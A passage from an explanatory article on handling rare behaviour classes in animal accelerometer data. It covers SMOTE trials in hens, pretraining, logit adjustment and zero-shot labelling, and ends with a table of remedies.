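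In *Evaluating Behavior Recognition Pipeline of Laying Hens Using Wearable Inertial Sensors*, Fujinami, Takuno and colleagues (2023) changed only the training data, which makes their comparison cleaner. They recorded eight hens, labelled 12 behaviours and tried SMOTE with and without an extra step that removes examples surrounded by other classes. With a small neural network, SMOTE alone raised F1 for six of the 12 behaviours, but the losses on the others outweighed the gains. With the extra step, F1 did not improve for any behaviour. A support vector machine also did best on the original data. Only LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, improved overall.

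One of the behaviours that got worse had only 40 windows, which SMOTE increased about 77-fold. Balancing also made the classifiers lose a larger share of their F1 when tested on a hen they hadn't trained on. This would be expected if the synthetic windows made the classifiers rely more on the habits of the few hens that supplied the real ones.

The three trials don't show whether balancing helps in general. The clearest gain was in recall for trotting in cats, and nobody checked whether a lower threshold would have raised recall as much. A fair comparison would use the same test animals with their natural class proportions, tune the threshold for each version of the classifier, and report recall and false positives for each behaviour.

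### What pretraining adds

Pretraining gives the classifier better features, which reweighting, resampling and changing the threshold do not. The network first trains on a large collection of other recordings or pictures, often without labels, and learns to respond to patterns such as a stride or a change of posture. It then needs only a few labelled examples to learn which combinations of these patterns mean "running".

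This helps in two ways. The rare class may lie further from the others in terms of the new features than in terms of the old ones, and there may be fewer features to estimate. The nearest-mean classifier with a shifted boundary shows how much each is worth with ten training windows of running:

| Features | Signal strength (s) | Recall on new windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.75 |
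| 1,000 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.96 |

The class count is the same in every row, so pretraining can make up for missing examples. A shifted threshold can do this only when the learned direction is already good. Pretraining makes existing differences in the data easier to use, but it can't recover anything the sensor failed to record. Adding a salt-water sensor would provide new differences. F1 can also stay low after pretraining if the class is rare. Even in the last row, the false positive rate of 4% would give an F1 of only 0.32 at 1% prevalence.

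Behaviour data partly support this. The pretrained network in the BEBE benchmark kept its lead when training data were scarce, but it improved results on both common and rare classes. In the British wildlife pictures, a pretrained network did about as well with a tenth of the training data. Neither result separately measures the effect on rare classes with only a handful of independent examples.

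How much of the pretrained network is retrained also matters. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that heavy fine-tuning, which retrains a large part of the network on the new data, hurts performance on rare classes. Logit adjustment shifts the boundary between classes on the assumption that new examples of a class look like its training examples. A rare class has too few training examples to guarantee this, and its new examples remain widely scattered in the network's features. The shift is then based on a distribution that doesn't match the new examples. Retraining only a small part of the network leaves it less room to memorise the few training examples.

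Large language models that accept images or text can classify from a written description, without any training examples of the class. A low class count in the biologist's own data therefore can't distort the decision boundary. The other problems of rarity remain, including the effect of prevalence on precision. The model's tendency to assign a label has no fixed relation to how common the behaviour is in the field, so the biologist still needs to check the threshold on labelled recordings. A description such as "scratching" may also not match the observers' definition.

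### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Sign that it will not help |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold or logit adjustment | Boundary too strict for the purpose | No threshold gives both acceptable recall and acceptable precision |
| Reweighting | Rare class has too little influence on training | Training recall is already near 100%, but test recall is low |
| Balanced batches or balanced forests | Batches or trees lack examples of the class | Nearly every batch or tree already contains several |
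| Discarding common examples | Common classes dominate training | Errors come from one lookalike behaviour that needs all its examples |
| SMOTE | Gaps between examples of one compact class | The class has separate sub-types, or its windows come from a few bouts |
| Pretraining | Too few examples to learn good features | The sensor doesn't register the difference between the behaviours |
| Recording more animals and bouts | Too few independent examples | Recall on new animals stays flat as bouts are added |
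| Another sensor or position | Weak signal | The classifier already ranks the windows well, and only the threshold is wrong |
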